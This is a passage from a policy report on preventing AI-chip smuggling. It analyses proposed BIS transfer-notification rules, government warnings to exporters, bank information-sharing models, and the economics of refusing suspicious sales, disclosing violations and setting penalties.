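None of these channels gives BIS a continuous record of who owns a chip. CSIS asked how the bureau, without its own record, could detect false statements from buyers about how much computing power they held. Grunewald and Fist's draft proposal would require companies to notify BIS whenever controlled AI hardware changed owner or location abroad, and BIS would keep the notices in a database. The duty would be separate from licensing, so it would apply even to sales that need no licence.

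Grunewald and Fist drafted a new section of the EAR, modelled on a reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. It would apply once a company's transfers involving a foreign place or party exceeded 100 controlled items within three months. The owner before the transfer would have to email BIS any purchase order and a standard spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would list each item's serial number, product name and export classification, the dates of the transfer, and the name, address and telephone number of both the new owner and whoever runs the new location. It would also show whether the owner had declared the item lost.

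The definitions are broad. A change of location is any move between two addresses, even between two buildings of the same company. A change of owner includes gifts, sales between affiliates and some mergers, but not loans or leases.

Here is how the database might look for an invented batch of 1,000 items.

| Date of transfer | Reported by | Serial numbers | New owner | New location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
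| 10 March | Server maker | 1–1,000 | Distributor | Warehouse, Singapore |
| 6 April | Distributor | 1–600 | Cloud company | Data centre, Johor, Malaysia |
| 20 June | Distributor | 601–750 | University | Campus, Jakarta |
| 2 September | Trading company | 801–920 | Hosting company | Data centre, Hanoi |

After June the distributor should still own 250 items, numbers 751 to 1,000. In September a trading company reports selling 120 of them, but no entry shows that it bought any. The distributor must have sold them without telling BIS. This gives an official a reason to visit the warehouse, which should hold the other 130. If the official counts 30, 100 are missing, and the distributor has to explain where they went.

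BIS could find the gap only because the trading company filed a report. If the distributor had sold all 250 to a smuggler and neither had reported the sale, the database would still have shown them in Singapore. The same is true of the 600 in Johor. A false or outdated entry comes to light when an honest company's report contradicts it, when someone visits the site, or when a serial number turns up in China. Even then the database would help, because BIS would know which company last reported owning the missing items.

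The proposal would have had mixed results if applied to the $120 million order from 2024. The seller would have reported the Malaysian shell company, the data centre's address and the servers' serial numbers. BIS may not have known any of this at the time. But the draft gives sellers until the end of the month after a transfer to report it, so a sale on 1 March might not be reported until 30 April. The servers stayed in Malaysia for only some weeks and might have left before the report was due. The shell company would surely not have reported their departure. A shorter deadline for large sales to new customers would give BIS a better chance of visiting the data centre before the servers leave.

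Smugglers could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting an order among several shell companies. How easy that would be depends on what counts as an item. The draft refers to an export classification that covers both computers and their components. If a server with eight chips counts as one item, a company could sell 100 servers, or 800 chips, every three months without reporting anything. Counting individual chips instead of servers would avoid this.

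BIS has adopted a narrow version of the idea. The November 2026 rule requires reports on sales to American-owned buyers in the five high-risk countries, and the reports cover resales as well as the original export. This is a useful precedent, but these buyers are probably the safest in those countries.

### Legal limits on sharing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, requires BIS to keep licence applications and evidence from investigations confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Export filings have similar protection under a separate law. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, since a competitor cannot use a freedom-of-information request to obtain their customer lists. It also keeps companies from learning from one another's reports. If a landlord tells BIS that a tenant's servers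 have disappeared, the bureau cannot freely pass the report to Nvidia. Congressional committees can still obtain the information on request, which matters to a company whose sales are politically controversial.

Reports can also reveal trade secrets. A purchase order shows prices, and a year of transfer notices would show how Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers. Officials who leak such material commit a crime, but hackers could still steal the database, which would also contain the addresses of many of the world's large AI data centres. According to CSIS, foreign data centres had to consider, among other things, whether they were willing to disclose trade secrets to the US government before seeking trusted status under the AI Diffusion Rule.

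Foreign law can prevent companies from sending information to the United States. European data-protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to authorities in other countries. This should be a minor obstacle to the notification proposal, which mostly concerns companies, addresses and serial numbers, but a larger one to sharing the identities of individual cloud users. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A Chinese cloud company that supplies a list of its users for an American licence might break that law. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that stricter customer checks also raise counterintelligence concerns for the countries subject to them, which gives those countries a reason to build their own computing power.

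Perhaps the greatest deterrent to reporting is the fear that a report will become evidence against the company that makes it. A company that discloses its own possible offence gives the government a written account of it, and American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. Even reporting somebody else carries a risk, because many duties under the EAR depend on what a company knows. If a server maker tells BIS on 1 May that a customer looks like a front, it creates a record of what it knew by that date. If it then delivers the rest of the order on 2 May, or had delivered the first half in April after seeing the same red flags, the report could be the strongest evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to drop the customer and say nothing. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious customers they report, but the EAR give exporters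 no comparable protection.

Routine notices avoid some of this problem because a distributor that reports every large transfer is not accusing anyone or admitting wrongdoing. BIS can draw its own conclusions from the pattern of transfers.

### The cost of reporting

Companies and their lawyers complain about the work involved. Morgan Lewis describes a "significantly heightened" burden under the China licences, because it says exporters need new systems for tracking domestic sales, evidence from their foundries about production capacity, detailed information on their buyers' customers, and extra time and money for laboratory tests. CSIS also describes a burden on foundries, whose duties extend to many chips unrelated to AI because the presumption covers everything made with the relevant processes.

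BIS expected the China rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to assemble the certifications. Its estimate for the extension of the foundry rule is more believable. It expected 20 more approved designers to spend 385 hours in total, or about 19 hours each, which is still a small amount for a company that designs advanced chips.

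Grunewald and Fist reply that their notification rule would cost little because large sellers probably track this information already and could automate the reports, while small distributors sell so few chips that they could fill in the form by hand. A sale of 101 chips would be worth around $5 million at the price of the Malaysian order, which was about $50,000 per chip including the server. If the report took an employee a whole day and cost $1,000, it would add only 0.02% to the price. The burden would be heavier for a cloud company that often moves machines between its own buildings, but BIS could reduce it by exempting moves within a registered site.

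Another objection is that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers that ask for less information. This is more serious, because the United States would then lose both the sale and the information. For now, however, buyers have few good alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Grunewald and Fist add that American demand is strong enough for Nvidia to redirect chips from doubtful customers in Asia to trustworthy ones at home.

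The proposal's proponents are less convincing when they say BIS could run it within its existing budget, with companies emailing spreadsheets. Software could match the serial numbers cheaply, but BIS would have to pay officials to follow up each mismatch by telephoning the distributor, visiting the warehouse and deciding what to do about the missing chips. BIS has already struggled to finish its end-use checks on time.

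## How governments warn companies, and how both can share information

A company can recognise a smuggler more easily if someone has told it what to look for. BIS publishes some warnings, as lists of names and descriptions of suspicious behaviour, and sends others privately to particular companies.

### Public warnings

The Entity List is the strictest public warning. Any seller can check it online, but so can smugglers. Officials from several departments have to vote on each addition, while a smuggler whose company is listed can register another company within days.

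Listed companies can also avoid the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least half, but it suspended the change in November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. This gap matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because exporters need a licence for the chips whenever the buyer has a Chinese parent company. But a seller that only checks the buyer's name against the list will miss the parent company.

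BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is meant to help sellers judge buyers who are not on any list. It sets out 11 red flags. Some concern the buyer's identity, such as a residential address, a website whose English and Chinese versions give conflicting information, or a refusal to say where the parent company is based. Others concern the chips' destination, such as a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder, or a cloud company that will not confirm that its users are from outside China. The guidance also recommends checking whether the buyer was founded after October 2022, getting the data centre to confirm in writing that the buyer may operate there and that the site has enough power, and giving extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

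These steps are voluntary, but a seller that ignores a red flag risks being treated as if it knew about the diversion. The guidance would have helped with the $120 million order from 2024, since the buyer was a new company with no record of using such chips, but it might not have exposed the scheme. Three hundred servers draw only about three or four megawatts, so a data centre just big enough for them would have escaped the extra scrutiny. The landlord could also have truthfully confirmed that the buyer rented space there.

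Some red flags are also too broad. Two apply to customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or who have bought many more since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so these two red flags describe a large part of the AI industry. Sellers cannot refuse all of those customers, and the guidance does not explain how to weigh one red flag against another. A company that wants the sale will probably decide that it needs to see several red flags before refusing.

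### Private warnings

Guidance from BIS (2024) describes four kinds of private notice. Its examples mostly concern Russia, but BIS can use the same notices for chips bound for China.

| Notice | What BIS tells the company | What BIS expects the company to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | The names of foreign companies that appear to have sent sensitive goods to forbidden buyers | Look for red flags in any dealings with them, and resolve these before shipping |
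| Project Guardian request | To watch for a particular buyer, or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse or suspend the order and call the local BIS enforcement office |
| Red-flag letter | That an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of goods it bought before | Find evidence that explains the red flag; otherwise refuse the sale or apply for a licence |
| "Is informed" letter | That particular goods, buyers, destinations or activities now require a licence | Get the licence before going ahead |

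Only the "is informed" letter creates a new licence requirement. The others change what the company knows. For example, if BIS tells a server maker that a Thai customer sent the last servers it bought to China, another signed promise from that customer is not enough. The server maker needs positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and should keep a record of how it checked. If it ships without resolving the warning and a violation follows, BIS will treat the warning as a reason for a harsher penalty. A company that volunteers information in response to a Project Guardian request can expect credit for it in a later case, even an unrelated one.

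"Is informed" letters can also be much faster than new regulations. In August 2022, about six weeks before BIS published the October rule, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. In November 2024, after TSMC's component was discovered in Huawei processors, BIS reportedly used such a letter to make TSMC stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers.

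A private letter warns only the companies that receive it. In early 2024 BIS sent companies the names of nearly 700 foreign suppliers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reports that a spokesperson would not explain why the bureau had not published the names. Many of them were already in a public database that the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative, had compiled from trade records, and BIS urged exporters to use that database.

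Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing a name can alert a suspect, reveal an intelligence source or ruin an innocent company. But these reasons are much weaker when the evidence comes from commercial trade data that anyone can buy. BIS could publish names found in such data with a note advising further checks, and save private letters for sensitive information.

Warnings also tend to come late. BIS sends a red-flag letter about a customer's past diversion, and by then a shell company may have already served its purpose. BIS can also be slow to explain the law. It took a year to clear up the confusion over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, although the licence requirement dated from November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) points out.

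The letters are also mostly one-way. A company that receives a supplier list has no routine way to add names it has found itself, or to learn what other companies know about the same buyer. Banks have had arrangements for sharing this kind of information since the early 2000s.

### How banks and investigators share information

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a crime, and it is not allowed to tell the customer. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.8 million reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and 464 government agencies have access to the search tool.

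In 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing from a bank or other business. These filings include routine reports of large cash payments as well as suspicious activity reports. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. Investigators seem to use the filings mainly to learn more about people they already suspect, which is valuable but different from discovering unknown criminals.

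Section 314(a) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask thousands of banks at once whether they have done business with a suspect. In the procedure FinCEN (2025) describes, an agency certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing and gives FinCEN the suspect's name and other identifying details. FinCEN posts new names on a secure website every two weeks. Banks must search for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and other transactions in the past six months, and they have two weeks to report any match. A match is only a lead, so the agency still needs a subpoena or similar order to get the documents.

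In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each name. Demand has been steady, with the total number of requests processed rising from 8,125 by early September 2025 to 9,091 by late June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). The figures do not include how many responses led to a conviction, but an investigator would struggle to find as many matches by telephoning banks.

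Section 314(b) lets banks share information with each other voluntarily, and gives those that register a "safe harbour" from lawsuits over what they share. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned such sharing in their suspicious activity reports. Those mentions appeared in some 65,480 reports, a little over 1% of the total. Uncertainty about the law may be one reason the numbers are low. In June 2026 FinCEN made clear that banks can share information about suspected fraud, including in real time. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that banks still may not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator now at the law firm Davis Polk, pointed out in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no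 court has tested the safe harbour, so judges might not accept FinCEN's reading of it.

Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began as a pilot in 2015, goes further by having vetted staff from large banks meet investigators regularly to discuss live cases. Each bank checks its own records, and the taskforce, which the National Crime Agency hosts, sends more general alerts to the rest of the industry. The Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets companies give the agency information without breaching confidentiality.

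The agency credits the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. Banks also identified over 7,400 suspect accounts. These results are respectable for a small group, though some of the investigations would surely have succeeded without its help. But £86 million is tiny compared with the more than £100 billion that the agency thinks criminals may launder each year through Britain or British companies.

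### What banks can see of smuggling

BIS and FinCEN have already used this system for export controls. In June 2022 and May 2023 they issued joint alerts that described how buyers for Russia evade the rules, and asked banks to put a code in any related suspicious activity report so that BIS agents could find it. A third alert in November 2023 covered the rest of the world. BIS said it hoped the new reports would help it trace goods including advanced semiconductors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023). The alert listed 13 red flags, including customers who overpay, change the payment route at the last minute, or refuse to identify the final user.

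FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* analyses the response to the Russia alerts. From June 2022 to July 2023, FinCEN received 333 reports with the code, covering almost $1 billion of suspicious activity. In one case, an American maker of parts for fluid systems stopped receiving payments from Russia in October 2022 and began receiving them from a company in Central Asia. A bank could see that change without any technical knowledge of the parts.

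In a statement published by FinCEN, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, said BIS had used the reports to open investigations and add companies to the Entity List. FinCEN's analysis does not count the investigations or the listings, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 333 reports were useful. It does show the reports' main weakness. In most cases the transaction details did not identify the exact goods, and banks often had to infer them from the customer's line of business. The bank that handled the $120 million order may likewise not have known that the money was for restricted chips.

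### What a pump maker can see

The nuclear trade is a closer comparison, because the seller knows exactly what the buyer wants. Leybold, a German company, makes vacuum pumps and related equipment. Most of its customers are ordinary factories and laboratories, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium also need a vacuum. In the 1980s Leybold sold equipment that went to the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and Iraq, and United Nations inspectors found some of it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992, after years of bad publicity, the company adopted a charter that put non-proliferation ahead of profit. It began turning down suspicious orders even when they were legal, and reporting suspicious inquiries to the German government.

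An inquiry is useful to the government even if no sale follows. When a trading company asks for pumps suited to a centrifuge plant but cannot say what they are for, it reveals something about what a weapons programme lacks and who is buying for it. If the pump maker reports the inquiry, officials can warn other pump makers before the buyer contacts them. Germany has a system of early-warning letters for this purpose.

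King's College London set up Project Alpha in 2011, with support from the British government, to encourage more companies to behave this way. It wrote guidance for exporters, trained their staff, and used trade records and other public sources to study how countries such as Iran and North Korea bought what they needed. A university can publish its findings without exposing an intelligence source, and nervous companies may find it easier to talk to a university than to an enforcement agency. But a university cannot stop a shipment or protect a company from prosecution.

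The evidence from the nuclear trade is mostly anecdotal. Nobody knows how many pumps Iran would have bought if Leybold had not reported potential customers, and a company that advertises its vigilance may drive buyers to other suppliers. Still, Leybold's change shows that a firm can stay in business while reporting them, and that its engineers and sales staff can recognise things a bank would miss.

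Chip companies would find this harder. A pump's specifications can suggest how the buyer intends to use it, but a genuine start-up and a smuggler order the same Nvidia servers. Sellers have to rely more on facts about the buyer, such as its owners, funding and data centre, and they need other companies to supply some of those facts.

### When companies report too much

Requiring chip companies to report every suspicion, with heavy penalties for failing to do so, can backfire. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) explains why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a study of money laundering. A bank knows more than the government about how suspicious a transaction is, and the government wants it to report only the transactions that deserve attention. But if the bank faces a large enough fine whenever an unreported transaction turns out to be criminal, it will report harmless ones too, and the government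 can no longer tell from the reports which transactions the bank finds most suspicious.

A simplified calculation shows how this might work for chips. Suppose a report costs a distributor $1,000 to prepare, and BIS has a 10% chance of later discovering any diversion that the distributor failed to report. Let *p* be the probability that a given order will end in diversion, and *F* the penalty for not reporting it. The distributor saves money by reporting whenever

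*p* × 0.1 × *F* > $1,000.

A company facing a $100,000 penalty will report orders with more than a 10% chance of diversion. If the penalty is $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which probably covers orders from almost every new customer in Southeast Asia.

Now suppose that BIS can investigate 100 reports a year. Under the smaller penalty, distributors might send 100 reports, 20 of which concern real smugglers, and BIS would find all 20. Under the larger penalty, they might send 5,000, 50 of which concern real smugglers. If the reports all look alike, BIS would have to pick 100 at random and would find one smuggler on average, even though it had received more information about smuggling.

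Takáts found signs of this in the United States, where fines and reports both rose after the USA PATRIOT Act while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. Takáts recommends smaller fines and even charging banks a fee for each report, which would encourage them to send only the reports they think have merit.

A fee would make little sense for chips now, because BIS receives too few reports. The result also depends on investigators being unable to sort the reports they receive. But software can search millions of reports for a name or serial number, which is how tax investigators seem to use FinCEN's database, and even a weak report can help once investigators have another reason to suspect the buyer. The routine transfer notices that Grunewald and Fist propose largely avoid the problem, because the seller does not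 have to judge how suspicious a sale is.

### Should chip companies copy banks?

In *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that chip companies have put profits before compliance, and that American chips have ended up in Russian weapons as a result. Large banks, in contrast, often employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect massive fines if they fail. Schneier and his co-author want BIS to raise its penalties sharply and the government to name offenders publicly. They also want chip companies to give compliance officers a place in senior management, and to audit their customers and their customers' customers.

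The argument about incentives is sound, but some of the evidence is weak. One example is the $6.4 billion in penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2022, a figure that covers all kinds of securities violations and includes profits that offenders had to give back. Another is TD Bank, which paid almost $2 billion over its failure to control money laundering. That case shows that regulators punish banks severely, but also that a very large bank with a compliance department can still fail.

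BIS could impose heavier penalties without causing the flood of reports that Takáts describes by punishing reckless sales severely and missed reports lightly. A distributor that faces a large penalty for selling to an obvious front company has good reason to investigate the buyer and refuse the sale, but the same penalty for failing to report a doubtful inquiry would give it good reason to report everything.

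The two trades differ most in what happens after a transaction. Money usually moves from one regulated bank to another, and a bank can watch a customer's account for years. A server maker may lose track of a server the day it is delivered. The next owner may be a trading company in a country where computer resellers need no licence and no inspector reviews their customer checks. American banks can share names under section 314(b) because the other members are regulated too, but Nvidia would have less reason to trust a reseller with the same information.

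Chip companies, however, have an important advantage over banks. Banks handle so many payments that they need software to pick out suspicious ones, and it produces many false alarms. Orders for hundreds of AI servers are rare enough for a person to examine each one, call the data centre and ask who will pay. Chip companies therefore probably do not need compliance departments as large as a bank's. They need a few investigators who can delay a very large sale, and someone outside the company they can take questions to.

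### What already exists

The United States and its allies have built several parts of a system for sharing information, mostly for governments. In 2023 BIS and the Justice Department created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to investigate the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. According to BIS's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025), the strike force had by then brought 26 criminal cases. In June 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to exchange information on export violations, including trends in how smugglers buy goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the five countries also wanted stronger enforcement partnerships with industry. BIS had already placed an analyst inside Canada's border agency, according to its *Export Enforcement Year in Review 2022*. BIS also publishes a list, with the European Union, Japan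 and Britain, of 50 categories of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, so that companies know which orders to examine most closely.

FinCEN Exchange is the nearest thing to a forum that includes companies. It is a voluntary programme in which financial firms, other businesses and investigators discuss particular crimes. FinCEN's listed topics for fiscal 2025 include fentanyl, Iran, fraud and human trafficking, but not AI chips. FinCEN could hold a session on chip smuggling with BIS, Nvidia, the main server makers and their banks without a new law. This would be an easy way to find out whether these companies have anything useful to tell each other.

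### What a chip exchange would need

A standing information exchange could begin with Nvidia, AMD, the main server makers and their biggest distributors, because they see the largest orders. It would also need banks, freight forwarders and data centre landlords in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because they can see what happens after a sale. BIS could run it, with help from FinCEN and the intelligence agencies.

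Some members might be involved in smuggling, as prosecutors allege of people at Supermicro, so BIS should not give every member access to every report. The procedure under section 314(a) is a better model because it lets investigators ask many companies a narrow question while each keeps its own records. If a landlord in Johor reported that a tenant had removed 300 servers after five weeks, BIS could send the tenant's name to the other members. A server maker would recognise a customer, a bank would find out who had paid, and a forwarder might know where the machines were going. BIS could then warn every member about the broker behind the order.

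The banks' timetable would be too slow for chip shipments. If FinCEN posts names every two weeks and banks have another two weeks to answer, an investigator may wait almost a month, and the servers could be in China by then. An information exchange for chips would need answers within a day or two, at least for large shipments.

Leaving the records with the companies would also protect their data better than a central database would, since hackers could steal only the names under investigation and the replies. BIS would still have to pass some confidential information from one company to another, which would require either the Secretary of Commerce's approval or a change in the law.

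Members would need legal protection. A buyer that a company wrongly reports as a smuggler might sue. Competitors that exchange names and then all refuse the same customer could be accused of organising a boycott, which antitrust law forbids. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a precedent by protecting companies from both kinds of claim when they shared information about hacking. Given the doubts about section 314(b), Congress would do better to write such protection into law than to rely on an agency's guidance. It could also limit the use of a report as evidence against the company that sent it. But the protection should not cover sales that a company makes after it becomes suspicious, or a seller could report a buyer and still ship to it without liability.

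Buyers also need some protection from mistaken reports. BIS could make each warning expire on a set date unless an official renews it, and give buyers a way to prove that they are genuine.

The most useful warnings may come from secret intelligence, so some employees at the largest companies would need security clearances and the authority to stop an order without telling the sales department why. Clearances are less practical for distributors and landlords abroad, which would have to rely on versions of the warnings that leave out the sources. Britain's taskforce similarly separates the vetted staff who discuss cases from the wider industry that receives alerts. BIS would also need more staff, because companies would soon decide the exchange was a waste of time if BIS didn't answer their questions or read their reports.

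Feedback on companies' reports is the easiest information for BIS to provide. Within a fixed period, BIS could tell a company whether the buyer it reported seemed genuine or remained under suspicion, or whether the check was inconclusive. The company would learn which suspicions were worth reporting, and could go ahead with a sale it had wrongly delayed. BIS could also publish how many reports it receives each year and how many lead to a site visit, a seizure or an addition to the Entity List. A tenfold rise in reports with no rise in seizures would suggest that companies were reporting to protect themselves.

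## Why a company would cooperate

A company that turns away a suspicious buyer gives up a sale, and one that reports its own violation risks a penalty. Some companies will do these things on principle, but even Leybold, the pump maker, changed its practices only after years of bad publicity. To get less principled firms to cooperate, a government has to consider what they gain and lose by cooperating.

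### When refusing a sale pays

Suppose that a seller would earn a margin *m* from a doubtful sale, and that if it goes ahead it has a probability *p* of paying a penalty *F*. A seller that cares only about money will refuse when

*pF* > *m*.

Suppose a $100 million order has a 70% margin and the penalty is twice the order's value. Then *m* is $70 million and *F* is $200 million, so the seller refuses only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 35%.

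Few sellers will think the risk is that high, because they pay a penalty only if the chips reach a forbidden buyer, BIS finds out, and BIS shows that the seller broke the rules. If there is a 50% chance that the buyer is a smuggler, and BIS penalises the seller in one out of five such cases, *p* is only 10%. The expected penalty is then $20 million, and the seller takes the order.

A distributor that earned 5% on the same order would refuse at any risk above 2.5% if it could pay $200 million, but many distributors could not. In 2026 BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty on Coastal, a maker of semiconductor equipment, over sales to subsidiaries of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that BIS suspended the penalty for a year because Coastal had limited ability to pay, and ordered staff training and an internal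 audit. A huge fine therefore deters a small reseller less than the formula implies.

Nvidia, on the other hand, may lose much less than its full margin by refusing a sale. When chips are scarce, it can sell the same ones to somebody else, so the profit it loses, *m*, is only the difference in profit between the two sales, which may be close to zero. Cooperation therefore costs it little during a shortage and more once supply catches up. A shortage does less to reduce the loss for a distributor that already has the servers in its warehouse and has found only one keen buyer.

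Authorities can also lower the break-even point by confiscating the profit. In the example, the seller would then risk $270 million instead of $200 million, and would refuse the sale if the chance of a penalty were above 26%.

### When disclosing a violation pays

After a sale, the seller has already earned its margin, so it can either disclose the sale and pay a reduced penalty now or risk the full penalty later. Disclosure saves money when the reduced penalty is below the expected penalty, *pF*. If disclosure halves a $200 million penalty, the company saves money only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. This threshold depends only on the discount, so a 90% discount would lower it to 10% whatever the size of the full penalty.

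BIS's current penalty guidelines do offer a 50% discount. They distinguish ordinary cases from "egregious" ones, which are particularly serious because, for example, the company acted recklessly or harmed national security. For a single $100 million sale, the base penalties would be as follows:

| Type of case | Company discloses | BIS finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
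| Egregious | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million |

The $200 million is the legal maximum for a sale of this size, twice the value of the transaction. BIS then raises or lowers the base penalty according to the facts, and one reason to raise it is a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation. If hiding a violation led BIS to treat an ordinary case as egregious, the company would be comparing $50 million for disclosing with $200 million if caught. Disclosure would then have the lower expected penalty whenever the risk of being caught was above 25%.

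Most companies that disclose do better than the table suggests. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that, according to BIS, nearly all past disclosures have ended in a warning letter or no action. If a company with an egregious $100 million violation expects a one-in-five chance of paying the full $100 million after it discloses, its expected penalty is $20 million, and disclosing is the better financial choice if the risk of being caught otherwise is above 10%. But many disclosures concern small mistakes, so the average outcome may be a poor guide for a company that has sold hundreds of servers to a front for the Chinese military.

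Criminal law now gives companies a larger incentive. Under a Justice Department policy from March 2026, a company that discloses an export violation, cooperates and fixes the problem can normally expect prosecutors to decline the case. The presumed outcome used to be a non-prosecution agreement, in which a company avoids charges by accepting conditions, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies that fall short of the policy's requirements can still get one. In autumn 2026 Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment, got the first of these "near-miss" agreements, over sales to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer (MLex, *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case*). It also faced penalties of more than $2.5 million (Appel, 2026, *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*).

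These calculations treat the company as one decision-maker, though its managers may have other interests. A decision not to prosecute the company doesn't protect its employees, so an executive who approved an illegal sale may prefer silence even when disclosure would save the shareholders money. Rewards for whistleblowers make silence riskier, because somebody else in the company becomes more likely to report the sale first.

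### How the law can reward ignorance

Investigating a new buyer costs little compared with the value of a large order, but the seller may lose the order as a result. If there is a 20% chance that the investigation will expose a smuggler, an honest seller with a $70 million margin at stake can expect to lose $14 million by investigating. A seller that doesn't investigate keeps the order and, where liability depends on knowledge, may also escape a penalty.

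The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed a related problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). When a company monitors its employees, it deters some of them from breaking the law, but it also produces records and witnesses that help the government find the remaining violations. If the company pays the same penalty whether or not it monitors, the second effect can outweigh the first, leaving the company better off not monitoring.

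In an invented example, a distributor makes ten illegal sales a year, and BIS catches 10% of them and fines it $10 million for each. The distributor can expect to pay $10 million a year in fines. It then hires compliance staff, who prevent four of the sales, but the records they keep raise BIS's chance of catching each of the other six to 30%. The expected fines rise by 80%, to 6 × 0.3 × $10 million, or $18 million, even though the distributor makes 40% fewer illegal sales. If BIS halved the fines for companies with good monitoring, the distributor would expect to pay $9 million, slightly less than before it hired the staff.

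Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to keep the basic penalty high and reduce it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The BIS guidelines broadly follow this approach. When it sets a penalty, BIS considers whether the company had an adequate compliance programme and whether that programme uncovered the problem. It can also give credit for helping to investigate somebody else, or for past tips that led to enforcement. A distributor that reports suspicious buyers may therefore be treated more leniently if it later makes a mistake of its own.

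The guidelines also try to discourage companies from avoiding knowledge of violations. BIS considers whether red flags should have alerted the company, and whether managers would have known about the violation if they had taken reasonable care. It also looks for business arrangements that a company designed to keep itself from knowing. For example, if Nvidia told its distributors never to mention their customers' names, that instruction could count against it.

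BIS applied these principles in 2025 to Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools. Cadence had sold to a Chinese customer that was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. Cadence had installed equipment on the university's campus, and the customer and the university shared staff. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS concluded that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. Cadence's lawyers eventually noticed the connection and worked to end the relationship, but Cadence then continued to supply another company linked to the university. Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

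BIS's harsher treatment of companies that hide violations applies only to violations they have found, so a company that never audits its old sales can still avoid it. BIS can criticise the company for a weak compliance programme, but only after discovering the violation some other way. For most chip sales, skipping the audit remains the cheapest option for a company that expects BIS not to check.

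The foundry due diligence rule avoids this problem, because a foundry that knows nothing about an advanced chip must presume the chip is restricted and cannot freely ship it. After BIS tightened this presumption in November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The pause shows how strong the incentive is, but it also threatens the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A similar presumption for AI servers could apply only to large orders from new buyers, which would spare most legitimate trade.

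### What violators have paid

Recent settlements show how BIS uses its discretion.

| Company and year | Goods and buyer | Self-disclosed? | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Silicon wafers, to a listed Chinese company | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies, 2024 | Transistors and related parts, to Russia | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
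| Exyte, 2026 | Equipment for a chip factory, to SMIC Beijing | Yes | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and car software, to Huawei | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines, to SMIC | No credit for disclosure | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |

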